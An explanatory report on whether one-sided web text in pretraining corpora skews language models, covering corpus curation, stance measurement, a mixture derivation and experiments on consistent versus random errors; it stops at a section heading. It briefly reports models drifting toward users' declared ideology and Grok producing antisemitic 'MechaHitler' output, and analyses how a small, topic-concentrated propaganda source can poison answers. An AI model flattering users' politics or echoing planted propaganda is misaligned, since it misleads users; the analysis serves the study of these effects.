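# Whether ideological text scraped from the web can skew a large language model through its pretraining data

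## How a language model learns from scraped text, and what it means to skew one

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers train it on trillions of words, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions fit the text closely. Most of those words come from the public web, including encyclopaedia articles, recipes and court rulings, but also party newspapers, state news agencies and blogs that argue one side of every question. Whether the one-sided text skews the finished model is disputed. Many people think it can't do so by much, because the web contradicts itself and developers clean the text before training and correct the model afterwards. Others see chatbots whose answers lean one way and attribute this to the training text. Judging between these views requires knowing how text gets into a model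 and what would count as skewing it.

### From a web page to a chatbot

The companies behind the best-known chatbots publish little about their training text, so the clearest account of how a model is trained covers an open one, Olmo 3, made by the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) described every stage of the process, and they released the training text.

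Their main source was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that automated programs gather by following links. They took 104 of its snapshots, with a cutoff at the end of 2024, which together held 252.6 billion documents. They then curated these pages, filtering, deduplicating and mixing them into a corpus (the body of text a model trains on). The first filters removed addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and pages without English text. This left about 38.8 billion documents, two-thirds of which were exact duplicates. The team removed those duplicates, then near-copies, such as one article on several sites under different headers, and then repeated passages inside documents. After these steps, 9.7 billion documents were left.

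One classifier sorted these pages into 24 topics, including "Politics", and another gave each page a quality score. The second classifier was trained on collections of questions with helpful answers as examples of high quality, and on a sample of ordinary web pages as examples of low quality. None of these steps tests whether a page is true or takes sides, so a careful, well-written piece of advocacy could score well.

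The team decided how much of each topic to include by training many tiny models on different mixtures and choosing the mixture that was predicted to give the best results on a set of test tasks. The chosen mixture had far more science and software than the web does. Within a topic, the highest-scoring pages could be included up to seven times, while the lowest-scoring were removed. A source can therefore make up a much larger or smaller share of the corpus than of the web. The final mix contained 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), of which 76% came from web pages and 0.04% from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks.

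Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, consists of a single exercise on this corpus: given the text so far, predict the next token. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms*, write the quantity that training maximises, for a text of *n* tokens, as

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is a token, *x<sub>&lt;i</sub>* is everything before it, and *P* is the probability the model gives to that token in that place. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned, so that the sum would be slightly higher. If the batch contains the sentence "The president of the United States in 2024 was Biden," the model becomes more likely to produce "Biden" after the same opening, and also when asked who was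 president that year.

Training rewards a model for matching the text, whatever the text contains. Ye and colleagues point out that when a corpus holds several answers to one question, training raises the probability of all of them, typically without any record of who wrote each one or when. Suppose that 100 otherwise identical passages continue the words "The reform was" with "overdue" 80 times and with "reckless" 20 times. The model scores best on these passages when it gives the two words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Real passages always differ in other ways too, and a model can learn to expect different words in a party newspaper than in a law review. But all else being equal, the model's predictions reproduce the proportions in the corpus, which is why someone might worry about ideological text in it.

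Olmo 3 then went through midtraining, which was mostly the same training on another 100 billion tokens of more selectively chosen text, and a short stage that taught it to handle long documents. The midtraining mix again included scraped text. Just over a fifth of it was high-scoring Common Crawl pages, and another 6% was multiple-choice questions that a different language model had written from Reddit discussions.

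Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example dialogues. In preference training, it trains on pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that pass some check. These steps use little data compared with pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) followed the Olmo team's procedure for the first two steps, using 2.1 million dialogues and then 150,000 pairs. About 300,000 of the dialogues came from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with chatbots, so users' opinions can also enter the training data at this stage.

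After post-training, the weights no longer change, and text reaches the model only as input. The developer puts standing instructions before every conversation, for instance to stay neutral on contested subjects. Many chatbots also use retrieval, in which the system fetches web pages when a user asks a question and adds them to the model's input. When a chatbot repeats the line of a state news agency, the line may come from pretraining or from an article the system fetched a few seconds earlier, and the user cannot easily tell which. To isolate the effect of training, a researcher has to switch retrieval off and hold the developer's instructions fixed.

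### Ideological text and false text

In this report, ideological text means text that consistently favours one political or doctrinal position, whether or not its factual claims are true. Misinformation means text whose factual claims are false. A good deal of propaganda is both, but text can be one without the other. A newspaper that reports every crime by an immigrant and no crime by anybody else can favour a political position without printing a false sentence. A web page that gives the wrong boiling point for ethanol is misinformation but isn't ideological. Ye and colleagues make a similar point about web corpora, in which even correct information can carry conflicting perspectives. Even a perfect filter for false claims would therefore let much ideological text through.

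The border between ideological and neutral text is harder to draw. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev et al., 2025) gives the example of a text that describes a country's tax system. It reads as plain information, but a very slight change turns it into a text about the system's inefficiencies, which is arguably ideological. For the same paper, two annotators labelled 200 documents from a training corpus as supporting, opposing or neutral on eight policy areas. Their agreement averaged about 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It was 0.89 on environmental protection but only 0.48 on restrictive financial policy. Any count of the ideological text in a corpus is subject to the same uncertainty.

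### Five things people mean by influence

People who say that propaganda has "got into" a model may mean any of five things. In an invented example, a model has trained on thousands of articles from a state newspaper praising the Velda Dam, which brought electricity to two million people and drove 40,000 from their homes.

| What the model does | Example question or request | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
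| Recites a passage | Complete the sentence "The Velda Dam is the beating heart" | "of a nation that has chosen light over darkness." |
| Imitates a viewpoint on request | Write a speech for a supporter of the dam | "My friends, this dam will carry our children out of poverty." |
| Gives a slanted default answer | What did the dam do for the region? | "It brought electricity to two million people and modernised the valley." |
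| Asserts a false fact | Did the dam force anyone to move? | "No, nobody had to leave home." |
| Shifts in outlook across subjects | Should a court be able to halt a government building project? | "No. Courts should not stand in the way of national development." |

This report counts only slanted default answers, false assertions and shifts in outlook as skew. A slanted default answer gives the user one side of an open question, even though nothing in it is false. A false assertion misleads the user outright. A shift in outlook has the widest effect, because training on the newspaper's articles could change the model's answers about courts even if the articles never mentioned them. Recitation and imitation don't count as skew. Recitation shows that the text left a trace in the weights, and imitation shows that the model can reproduce a point of view. A historian might want both, and a model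 that had never been trained on propaganda would be poor at recognising it.

A language model can have a strong default stance on an issue and still argue the other side on request. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), a large test of writing assistance, combines 212 political issues, each worded neutrally, positively and negatively, with 3,916 request templates drawn from real users' prompts, such as "write a blog about". In experiments with 1,000 of the templates, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini took the same stance in at least half of its answers on 180 of the 212 neutrally worded issues, and on 111 of those 180 the stance was for or against. When the prompt called for a negative text, the model mostly wrote one on 197 issues. But the more one-sidedly positive it was about an issue by default, the less often it wrote a wholly negative text about it on request (a correlation of −0.65).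 A model that fails to argue one side more often than the other may therefore be skewed, although the ability to argue a side on request is not itself a sign of skew.

A default stance is not automatically a fault, either. GPT-4o-mini also wrote consistently negative texts about domestic violence and the Holocaust, and few people would want it otherwise. Skew, as the word is used in this field of questions, is about cause. Let *D* be a corpus, *T* a body of text inside it, and *s̄* a model's average score on some set of questions, for instance how favourably it describes the dam when nobody has asked it to take a side. Then

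$$\text{skew}(T)=\bar{s}(\text{model trained on } D)-\bar{s}(\text{model trained on } D \text{ without } T)$$

A model can lean heavily even if a given source didn't skew it at all, because the lean came from somewhere else. A source can also skew a model towards the centre, if the rest of the corpus leans the opposite way from that source.

### How researchers measure a stance

The oldest method uses questionnaires made for people. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the best known of these, the Political Compass Test. The test has 62 statements and places respondents on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Each statement has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

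Ceron and colleagues use a more careful version of the same idea. They start from 239 statements in voting advice applications, the websites that match voters to parties, from seven European countries. Each statement appears in its original form, in three paraphrases, as a negation and as an inversion of its meaning. Every one of those six forms goes to the model under 12 different instructions, 30 times each, which makes 2,160 answers per statement. The stance of model *m* on policy *p* is then

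$$\text{Stance}(p,m)=\frac{1}{|J_p|}\sum_{j\in J_p} a_{p,j}\, r_{m,j}$$

where *J<sub>p</sub>* is the set of statements that bear on the policy, *a* records whether agreeing with a statement favours the policy or opposes it, and *r* is the model's response on a scale from −1 to 1. A result near 1 or −1 means steady support or opposition. Near 0, the model goes back and forth.

The negated and inverted questions help detect a model that says yes to everything. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, includes both "Should men and women have the same rights?" and "Should men have more rights than women?" If a model answers yes to both, its answers show a habit of agreeing and can't be used to infer its stance on equality.

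Most published questionnaire results had far weaker safeguards than this, and Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* how much such results can depend on the format and wording of the questions. They found 12 earlier studies that had given language models the Political Compass Test, ten of which used prompts that forced the model to pick one of the four options. When they tested four GPT models without forcing a choice, three gave no valid answers and the fourth gave only one. Most of the invalid answers they examined set out both sides. When they did force a choice, the result depended on the wording. GPT-3.5's position on the test's two axes moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4) when they asked it to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a statement. Across ten such paraphrases, the spread for each of the two models they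 examined closely, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, was wider than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart in 2020. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself across paraphrases on 23 of the 62 statements. When they asked for a blog post or an opinion piece instead of a multiple-choice answer, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements and Mistral 7B did so on 23, while neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement.

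Those models are long out of date, but newer studies still find the problem. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) varied the language, the phrasing of the instruction, the order of the options and the persona that the prompt asked the model to adopt. Each of these shifted the Political Compass position of all seven models with more than a billion parameters (another word for weights). *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) adds the user's identity and the model's version to the list. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites an experiment on Brazilian politics in which many models moved towards whichever ideology the user had declared.

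This instability has limits. In the 2024 paraphrase test, both models' positions moved but always stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) had models vote on real parliamentary motions and then reworded the prompt. Smaller models occasionally changed their votes and larger ones rarely did, but the overall political pattern held under every rewording. *Political Ideology Shifts* defends the Political Compass on similar grounds, citing evidence that models lean the same way across different questionnaires. These results suggest that the rough direction of a model's lean is often reliable, but its size as measured by any one questionnaire is not. This makes skew hard to study, because one source among thousands is likely to have only a small effect, and a shift of one or two points on a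 chart is weak evidence when changing a verb can produce the same shift.

Open answers are closer to what users see, but they need a judge to classify them. In IssueBench, Röttger and colleagues used a language model to sort answers on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate class for refusals. They checked the model's labels against 500 answers that two of them had labelled by hand. The model often confused "only" with "mostly", but it almost never labelled a text in favour as a text against.

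People can also judge slant, and they find it easier to compare two answers side by side than to place one on an absolute scale. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers to more than 10,000 people in the United States. On 18 of the questions, the raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. This measures slant as Americans perceive it, and a panel in another country might place the centre elsewhere.

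Model judges are cheaper, but they have slants of their own. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often label neutral news articles as left-leaning. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compared two models as graders of political even-handedness, and some scores changed with the grader, most of all for Meta's Llama 4. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat the two sides of international conflicts, had two students score 50 pairs of answers without seeing any model's verdict. Both model judges agreed with each student less than the students agreed with each other, though the study had picked half of the pairs because the judges disagreed on them most.

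Subtracting one model's score from another's cancels a judge's bias only if that bias is constant. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) assumes that it is, but its own figures give some reason for doubt. Its three model judges ranked baseline leanings almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.91 between any two of them. They agreed less on how far an answer shifted once the prompt included a user's identity and opinion, with correlations from 0.38 to 0.76. Skew is also a shift, so judges are likely to agree less about it than about baseline leanings.

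### What different studies can prove

The simplest study design is an audit of outputs, in which researchers ask a finished model many questions and record its stance. A good audit can establish that a model leans one way, but not why. Röttger and colleagues found that models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on 17 of 20 American issues. They add that the cause might be a general instruction in training to be fair and kind, and that they could not rule out other explanations. The cause is also unclear in their most suggestive case. Qwen, a Chinese model, often wrote neutrally about internet restrictions in China where the other models were negative. Either Chinese web text or post-training by a company under Chinese law could produce that difference.

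Correlating the corpus with the output goes further by showing whether the training text leans the way the model does. Ceron and colleagues found a strong correlation across eight policy areas, which they describe as "associative rather than causal". All the corpora they examined, including those used for post-training, leaned in the same directions, so they had no model trained on text with opposite leanings for comparison.

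Continued pretraining is the first of these designs in which researchers intervene. They take a finished base model, train it further on a chosen set of documents, and measure what changes. Any further training changes a model a little, so they need a control to show that the documents caused the effect. The Olmo team's test of multiple-choice questions made from Reddit discussions had a proper control. They trained one copy of the model on five billion tokens of those questions and five billion of ordinary web text, and compared it with a copy trained on ten billion tokens of web text alone. The same comparison with partisan news in place of the questions would measure a skew. However, it would not reproduce the usual conditions of pretraining, where scraped text is mixed with trillions of other tokens and most of training is still to come. Text that comes last and in a concentrated dose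 may well have a larger effect than the same text would have had in the original corpus.

Training a model from scratch twice, once with the text and once without it, measures skew as the formula defines it. The version without the text should get neutral text of the same length instead, so that both models train equally long, and several runs of each help to separate the effect from chance variation between runs. This is expensive. Ettinger and colleagues put the making of one 32-billion-parameter model at 56 days on 1,024 processors, or about $2.75 million, and a proper test needs at least two models. Researchers who train from scratch therefore tend to use much smaller models and often stop before post-training. Their experiments can establish whether the text caused skew in the models they trained, but more evidence is needed to show whether the same skew would appear in a model hundreds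 of times larger, after post-training.

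## The argument that contradictory sources average out

One common view is that no single body of propaganda can move a model far, because the rest of the web pulls against it. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

1. The sources in a web corpus disagree, and their errors and slants point in different directions, so they cancel.
2. Any one source is a negligible share of the corpus.
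3. Curation removes much of the worst text, and training gives little weight to rare claims in the rest.
4. Post-training overwrites any slant that survives.

If these premises are true, skew(*T*) should be close to zero for any source *T*. Even if one premise fails, another may keep the skew small. Opposing text may cancel out a source that is too large to ignore, and a slant that remains after pretraining may still disappear later.

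*Consensus machines*, a 2025 essay in The Climate Brink by the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, comes closest to making the whole argument. Hausfather writes that pretraining makes common, consistent answers likely and rare ones unlikely, and that post-training then narrows many plausible replies to one, which pushes models further towards the mainstream. He is writing about settled science, such as climate change and vaccines, where one answer dominates expert writing. He doesn't claim that slants cancel on questions such as how high taxes should be, and he accepts that a developer can skew its own model on purpose.

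In *AIs Want to Be Honest*, Kevin Kelly is optimistic for a different reason. He argues that true statements support one another, while a false one fits badly with everything else. Maps, textbooks and novels all show London as the capital of England, so a model trained on them has many sources pushing it towards the right answer. This may well explain why a stray error does little harm. But the articles in a party newspaper also support one another, and many of their claims are judgements that no map or textbook can contradict.

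Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, argues that chatbots converge on one view of reality because they train on very similar corpora. His example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which described a video of an American immigration agent shooting a driver much as its rivals did, annoying many conservative users. But models that share a slanted corpus would also converge, and Matthews doesn't say that the errors in those corpora cancel. He compares the chatbots with mid-century American television news, which united viewers around a "limited and slanted consensus".

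Writers who reject the point about negligible shares also raise it. Brandizzi, in *The Digital Poisoners*, imagines a reader asking whether less than 1% of the data can affect a model, and answers yes. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that by November 2025, Common Crawl held roughly 40,000 English-language pages from Pravda, a network of websites that spreads Russian propaganda, among billions of pages in all. If the total were ten billion, that would be four pages in a million. DFRLab calls the figure "paltry" but expects the pages to skew answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy.

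### The evidence from mislabelled pictures

The best technical support for the argument comes from older research on image classifiers, programs that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks, which include language models, to recognise handwritten digits. For every correctly labelled picture, they added up to 100 randomly labelled ones. With 100 added, only 11 labels in 101 were right, compared with 10.1 expected by chance, yet their best network still read more than 90% of new digits correctly. The wrong labels pushed the network in different directions and, in their words, "roughly cancel out". Reaching 90% required more correct labels as the noise increased, from 2,000 with ten random labels for each correct one to 10,000 with 50.

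Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, explained why this works. Suppose that there are *K* classes, that each label is wrong with probability *α*, and that the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes. If *p<sub>k</sub>* is the true probability that a picture belongs to class *k*, the probability that it carries the label *k* is

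$$q_k=\frac{\alpha}{K-1}+\left(1-\frac{\alpha K}{K-1}\right)p_k$$

As long as *α* is below (*K* − 1)/*K*, the bracket is positive, so the class with the highest *p<sub>k</sub>* also has the highest *q<sub>k</sub>*. For ten digits, that limit is 90% wrong labels. If 80% of labels are wrong, a picture of a 3 is labeled 3 with probability 20% and labeled as each of the other nine digits with probability about 9%. A classifier picks the most likely label, so with enough data it still classifies the picture as a 3.

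This protection depends on the errors being scattered. Priebe and colleagues also tested a version in which every wrong label was the next class along, so that a mislabelled 3 was always labelled 4. The limit fell from 90% to 50%, because beyond that point pictures of a 3 are labelled 4 more often than 3. Rolnick and colleagues likewise found that performance held up only while the right label stayed slightly more common than any wrong one. They assumed that the errors came from a random process and were not chosen by anyone. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* that when someone does choose the errors, a classifier can give wrong answers with high confidence.

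Ideological text looks more like the case where all the mislabelled 3s are labelled as 4s, since a party newspaper errs in the same direction every day. The programs also differ in that a classifier outputs only its top choice, whereas a language model learns the whole spread of answers in its corpus.

### Why the result is a mixture

Reversing the sign of the quantity that pretraining maximises, and averaging it, gives the cross-entropy loss, which training minimises. For a single prompt *x*, let *q*(*y* | *x*) be the fraction of times that the corpus continues *x* with *y*, and let *p*(*y* | *x*) be the model's probability for the same continuation. The loss is

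$$H(q,p)=-\sum_y q(y\mid x)\,\log p(y\mid x)$$

To find the *p* that makes this smallest, compare any model with one that copies the corpus exactly, so that *p* = *q*. The difference between their losses is

$$H(q,p)-H(q,q)=-\sum_y q\,\log\frac{p}{q}\;\ge\;\sum_y q\left(1-\frac{p}{q}\right)=\sum_y q-\sum_y p\;\ge\;0$$

The sums run over the continuations that occur in the corpus. The first inequality holds because log *t* ≤ *t* − 1, with equality only when *t* = 1. The last step holds because the *q*s add up to 1 and the *p*s to at most 1. So only the copy reaches the minimum.

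In the earlier example, "The reform was" continues with "overdue" 80% of the time and with "reckless" 20%. A model that copies these proportions has an average loss of 0.50 (using natural logarithms), while one that gives each word equal probability has a loss of 0.69. A model that gives "overdue" a probability of 0.99 and "reckless" 0.01 has the highest loss of the three, 0.93, because its loss is large whenever "reckless" appears. Training therefore penalises a model for discarding the minority view.

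Longer answers follow the same rule, since the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Now divide the corpus by source. Every document that gives a certain answer comes from some source, so adding up the sources gives

$$p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{\text{sources}}p(\text{source}\mid\text{prompt})\times p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt, source})$$

The first factor is a given source's share of the text that matches the prompt. The second is how often that source gives the answer. The model doesn't need labels showing who wrote what, because the formula describes the proportions it has to match anyway.

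An ideal learner trained on equal parts left-wing and right-wing text would answer like a left-winger half the time and like a right-winger the other half. It would give centrist answers only as often as such answers appear in the corpus. Its average stance score would be 0, the same as a model that always answered neutrally, but a user who asked once would usually get one side's answer.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a toy experiment that produced such a mixture. Andreas generated 10,000 short articles for an imaginary encyclopaedia. A third of the simulated authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and a third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. He then trained a small language model on the articles without author labels. Of the articles the model then wrote, 31% fitted an author of the first type, 33% fitted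 an author of the second, and the remaining 36% fitted only an author who believed everything. The model had also learned to distinguish the types of author, which could be identified from its internal state with 98% accuracy after it had read five statements of a new article.

A model tends to keep the slant it starts an answer with rather than switch at random, because each word it writes becomes part of the prompt for the next. Suppose left-wing and right-wing text start with equal weight, and the first sentence of the answer is nine times as common in right-wing text. The weight on right-wing text then rises from 50% to 90%, and the rest of the answer will probably lean right too.

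A developer's instructions can change how much weight a model gives different sources, just as a user's wording can. In 2025, xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and Grok was soon calling itself "MechaHitler". Hausfather's Climate Brink essay attributes this to the training data, where text presented as politically incorrect is often racist or antisemitic, but it reports no experiment to support this. If he is right, the mainstream text in the corpus had not cancelled out the racist text, and a short instruction was enough to make Grok draw on it.

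Newer models may contradict themselves less than Andreas's argument suggests. He argued that a model trained on text by people with incompatible beliefs holds no beliefs of its own as a whole, and *Are language models rational?* (2024) similarly reasoned that incoherent training data should produce incoherent beliefs if the model captures the data properly. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) has since found that the most capable models are much less prone to incompatible answers, such as putting an event at 60% and then refusing a bet on it at 2:1 odds. If this extends to political questions, users would get consistent answers more often than the formula predicts, though those answers could still be slanted.

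### One corpus, two languages

The mixture formula also shows why a source shouldn't be measured by its share of the whole corpus. Suppose that 1,100 equally long documents discuss some question, and that all those from source A give one answer while all those from source B give the opposite. Suppose also that the prompt's language is the only clue to which documents are relevant.

| Language | Documents from A | Documents from B | How often an ideal learner gives B's answer | The same, if it always chooses the likeliest answer |
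|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 950 | 50 | 5% | 0% |
| Chinese | 20 | 80 | 80% | 100% |

The model's behaviour depends on B's share of the text on a given subject in a given language. B's share of all the documents, 130 of 1,100 or 11.8%, doesn't predict that behaviour in either language. DFRLab could be right about the Pravda pages for the same reason, since four pages in a million can be most of what exists on an obscure subject.

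The last column of the table depends on how the chatbot picks an answer from its probabilities. It can sample, so that an answer with a probability of 80% comes up 80% of the time, or it can always give the most likely answer. A setting called temperature covers the range in between. For one-word answers, a temperature of *t* raises each probability to the power 1/*t* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the Chinese figure stays at 80%. At 0.5 it rises to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0. In English, B's 5% falls to 0.3% at a temperature of 0.5 and approaches 0% as the temperature approaches 0.

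Choosing the most likely answer protects an image classifier from random labels, but here it removes whichever side is in the minority. Someone testing this model in English would conclude that B's propaganda had cancelled out, while someone using it in Chinese would never see A's answer. Ye and colleagues expect that models trained on conflicting answers may give several answers at random or only the most frequent one.

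The skew that a source causes follows directly. Let *w* be the share of source *T* within the topic, *s<sub>T</sub>* the average stance of its text, and *s*<sub>rest</sub> the average stance of everything else on the topic. An ideal learner that samples its answers has an average stance of *w s<sub>T</sub>* + (1 − *w*) *s*<sub>rest</sub> with the source and *s*<sub>rest</sub> without it, so

$$\text{skew}(T)=w\,(s_T-s_{\text{rest}})$$

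If B's answer scores 1 and A's scores −1, B's skew is 0.1 in English and 1.6 in Chinese, out of a maximum of 2. The more the other sources contradict B, the more its documents skew the answers. If the other sources all agreed with B, removing its documents would change nothing.

The example is invented, but Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* describes a real experiment in which adding Chinese state-coordinated text to a model's training data led to more pro-government answers.

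### When disagreement does cancel

A model's overall lean on a topic is the average stance of all the sources, weighted by their shares. If 400 sources of equal size each lean fully left (−1) or fully right (+1) at random with equal probability, the average will typically be only about 0.05 from neutral, and closer with more sources. Removing any one source would barely change the average. The averaging argument describes this case correctly.

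The argument fails when the sources tend to lean the same way. If each of 400 sources has a 60% chance of leaning one unit left and otherwise leans one unit right, the expected average is 0.2 units left, and adding thousands more sources of the same kind won't reduce it. A model that always chose the most likely answer would then give a left-wing answer every time, even though only about 60% of the sources lean left. Copying causes a similar problem, because 400 sites that reprint one news agency's articles all share the same slant.

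Cancelling also works for scattered factual errors. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, considers a corpus in which half the answers are correct and the other half are split evenly among *N* different errors. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.5/*N*. With ten errors, the correct answer is ten times as likely as any of them, so a model that picks the most likely answer can be right without any preference for truth. If it samples instead, it is still wrong half the time.

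The same arithmetic can favour propaganda. If a state agency repeats one account of an event in 30% of the text, and its critics divide the remaining 70% equally among ten different accounts, the agency's version is the most likely answer by a wide margin. Experiments are needed to show whether a consistent falsehood has any further advantage in training.

On many questions, sources may not disagree enough to cancel out. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025), a survey of research on contradictory data, cites a finding that Google returned conflicting evidence for only 25% of unambiguous factual questions. Political questions surely attract more conflict, but not necessarily in every language or on a subject that only one government writes about.

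Filtering changes the mixture only if it removes a larger share of one side's documents than of the other's. Discarding half of all the Chinese documents in the example leaves 10 from A and 40 from B, so B still has 80%. A filter would have to remove three-quarters of B's documents and none of A's to produce a tie. Quality scores don't measure slant, so there is no general reason to expect a filter to do this.

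Post-training happens after the mixture has formed, so we can't use the formula to determine how much slant post-training removes. Hausfather's description of many replies collapsing into one explains a loss of variety, but the effect on slant depends on which reply remains. The reply people prefer when comparing answers may be neither the most common nor the most balanced.

### Where real models depart from the formula

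The derivation assumes a model that can match any set of proportions exactly, but real models have limited capacity. Krestnikov trained models of four sizes on mathematical problems containing no false rules, then measured how each divided probability among up to 18 candidate answers, one of them correct. The model with 86 million parameters assigned 99.7% of the candidates' total probability to the correct answer, but the one with 3.5 million assigned it only 64.1%, although the wrong answers had never appeared in training. Modern chatbots are far larger, but they also have far more to store. On a topic with few documents, a model may fill the gaps with what it has learned about similar topics, which could either weaken a slant or introduce one.

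The two-language example also assumes that Chinese prompts draw only on Chinese text. A real model uses the same weights for every language, so some of what it learns in English carries over. If it pooled the two languages completely, it would give B's answer 11.8% of the time in both. Halfway between complete pooling and complete separation, it would give B's answer 46% of the time in Chinese, and the most likely answer in Chinese would switch from B's to A's. English text could thus protect Chinese users, but B's answer would become more common in English, rising from 5% to about 8%. Liu and Roth cite several studies in which models often gave inconsistent answers to the same question in different languages, so the pooling is evidently incomplete.

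Finally, the formula leaves out the order in which the text arrives, which matters because each adjustment to the weights can partly undo earlier ones. If B's 80 Chinese documents all came in the last batches, they could count for more than 80%, and if they came first, later text could weaken their effect. Developers usually shuffle the main corpus, which should even this out, but shuffling doesn't help with text that they save for the end of training, as the Olmo team did.

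## Random errors and consistent falsehoods

Whether errors in training data cancel out depends on how consistent they are. Image classifiers still work when many labels are wrong at random, but they fail with far fewer wrong labels when the errors all go in the same direction. In 2026, Krestnikov tested the same contrast on language models, using mathematics problems because their answers are clearly right or wrong. His results support the averaging argument for random mistakes, though less strongly than the usual test suggests, and give it almost no support for falsehoods that follow a rule.

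### One problem, two solutions

The main corpus contained 5,000 problems in algebra, calculus and arithmetic. Each appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one, and neither was labeled. One problem is to simplify 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x*, and the correct answer is 2*x* + 15. In the random version of the corpus, the wrong solution contains an arbitrary slip, so it might end in 2*x* + 11. In the coherent version, every wrong solution to a problem of this type follows the same false rule, *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*, which gives 2*x* + 5. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on each version, in four sizes from 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, and repeated each run from four random starting points.

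To score a model on a problem, he listed every wrong solution that his error generator could have produced for it. If *c* is the correct solution and *F* is the list of wrong ones, the score is

$$\text{share}(c)=\frac{P(c)}{P(c)+\sum_{f\in F}P(f)}$$

Half the solutions in the corpus are correct, so a model that copies the frequencies scores 50%, however many wrong solutions are on the list. A score clearly above 50% means that training favoured correct solutions beyond their frequency in the corpus. A score below 50% is harder to interpret, because a model that hasn't learned the algebra also spreads probability over wrong answers.

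Earlier tests of this kind compared the correct solution with a single wrong one. But if the correct solution has half of the probability and ten equally common errors share the other half, a model that only copies these frequencies makes the correct solution ten times as likely as any one error. The correct solution is then the more likely one in every comparison, with 91% of the probability in each pair, even though the model has no preference for the truth.

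In the 86-million-parameter models, the correct solution won 87.4% of the pairwise comparisons against random errors and held 77.6% of the probability in the average pair. Its share of the probability was 59.0% against the full list of wrong solutions. The models did favour the truth, but the pairwise figures overstate the margin above 50% by a factor of three or four.

Smaller models showed no such preference on this corpus, with shares of 18.6%, 31.6% and 44.1% in order of size. On a second corpus, where each problem appeared with only one solution, a smaller model also showed the preference. The share there was 57.6% at 12 million parameters and 59.4% at 86 million, the largest of these models.

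The preference also held with more noise. When Krestnikov put four random errors in the corpus for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter models gave the correct solution a probability of 36.1%, compared with the 20% expected from copying the frequencies. So when errors are scattered, training can give a correct answer a higher probability than its frequency in the data, although most of the probability in this case still went to wrong answers.

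This advantage disappeared against the single false rule, which the models treated much as they treated the true one. The correct solution's share was between 43.5% and 48.8% across the four sizes. Most of the shortfall from 50% comes from length. The false solutions were slightly shorter, and a shorter text tends to get a higher probability because fewer factors are multiplied together. On problems whose two solutions were equally long, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%, and on the second corpus it was between 49.3% and 49.9%.

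The difference also appeared in the models' written answers. When they always chose the most likely next token, the 86-million-parameter models trained on random errors solved 52.8% of problems, while those trained on the false rule solved 35.5%. Part of that gap arises because random errors split the probability among different wrong answers, so the correct answer is more often the most likely one.

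### When the false rule is more common

Krestnikov also varied how often the false rule appeared, though only in his smallest model, with 3.5 million parameters. When 60% of the solutions were false and the rest correct, the model gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs. When 80% were false, it did so in 90% of pairs. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one possible false solution.

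These figures count how often the false solution came out ahead. They don't show that the model exaggerated the majority view, because a model that reproduced the corpus's 40/60 split exactly would put the false solution, with its 60% share, ahead every time. This model did so less often, presumably because it was too small to learn the proportions exactly. The figures do show that the correct system had no advantage that could make up for appearing less often.

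### Larger models and predictable errors

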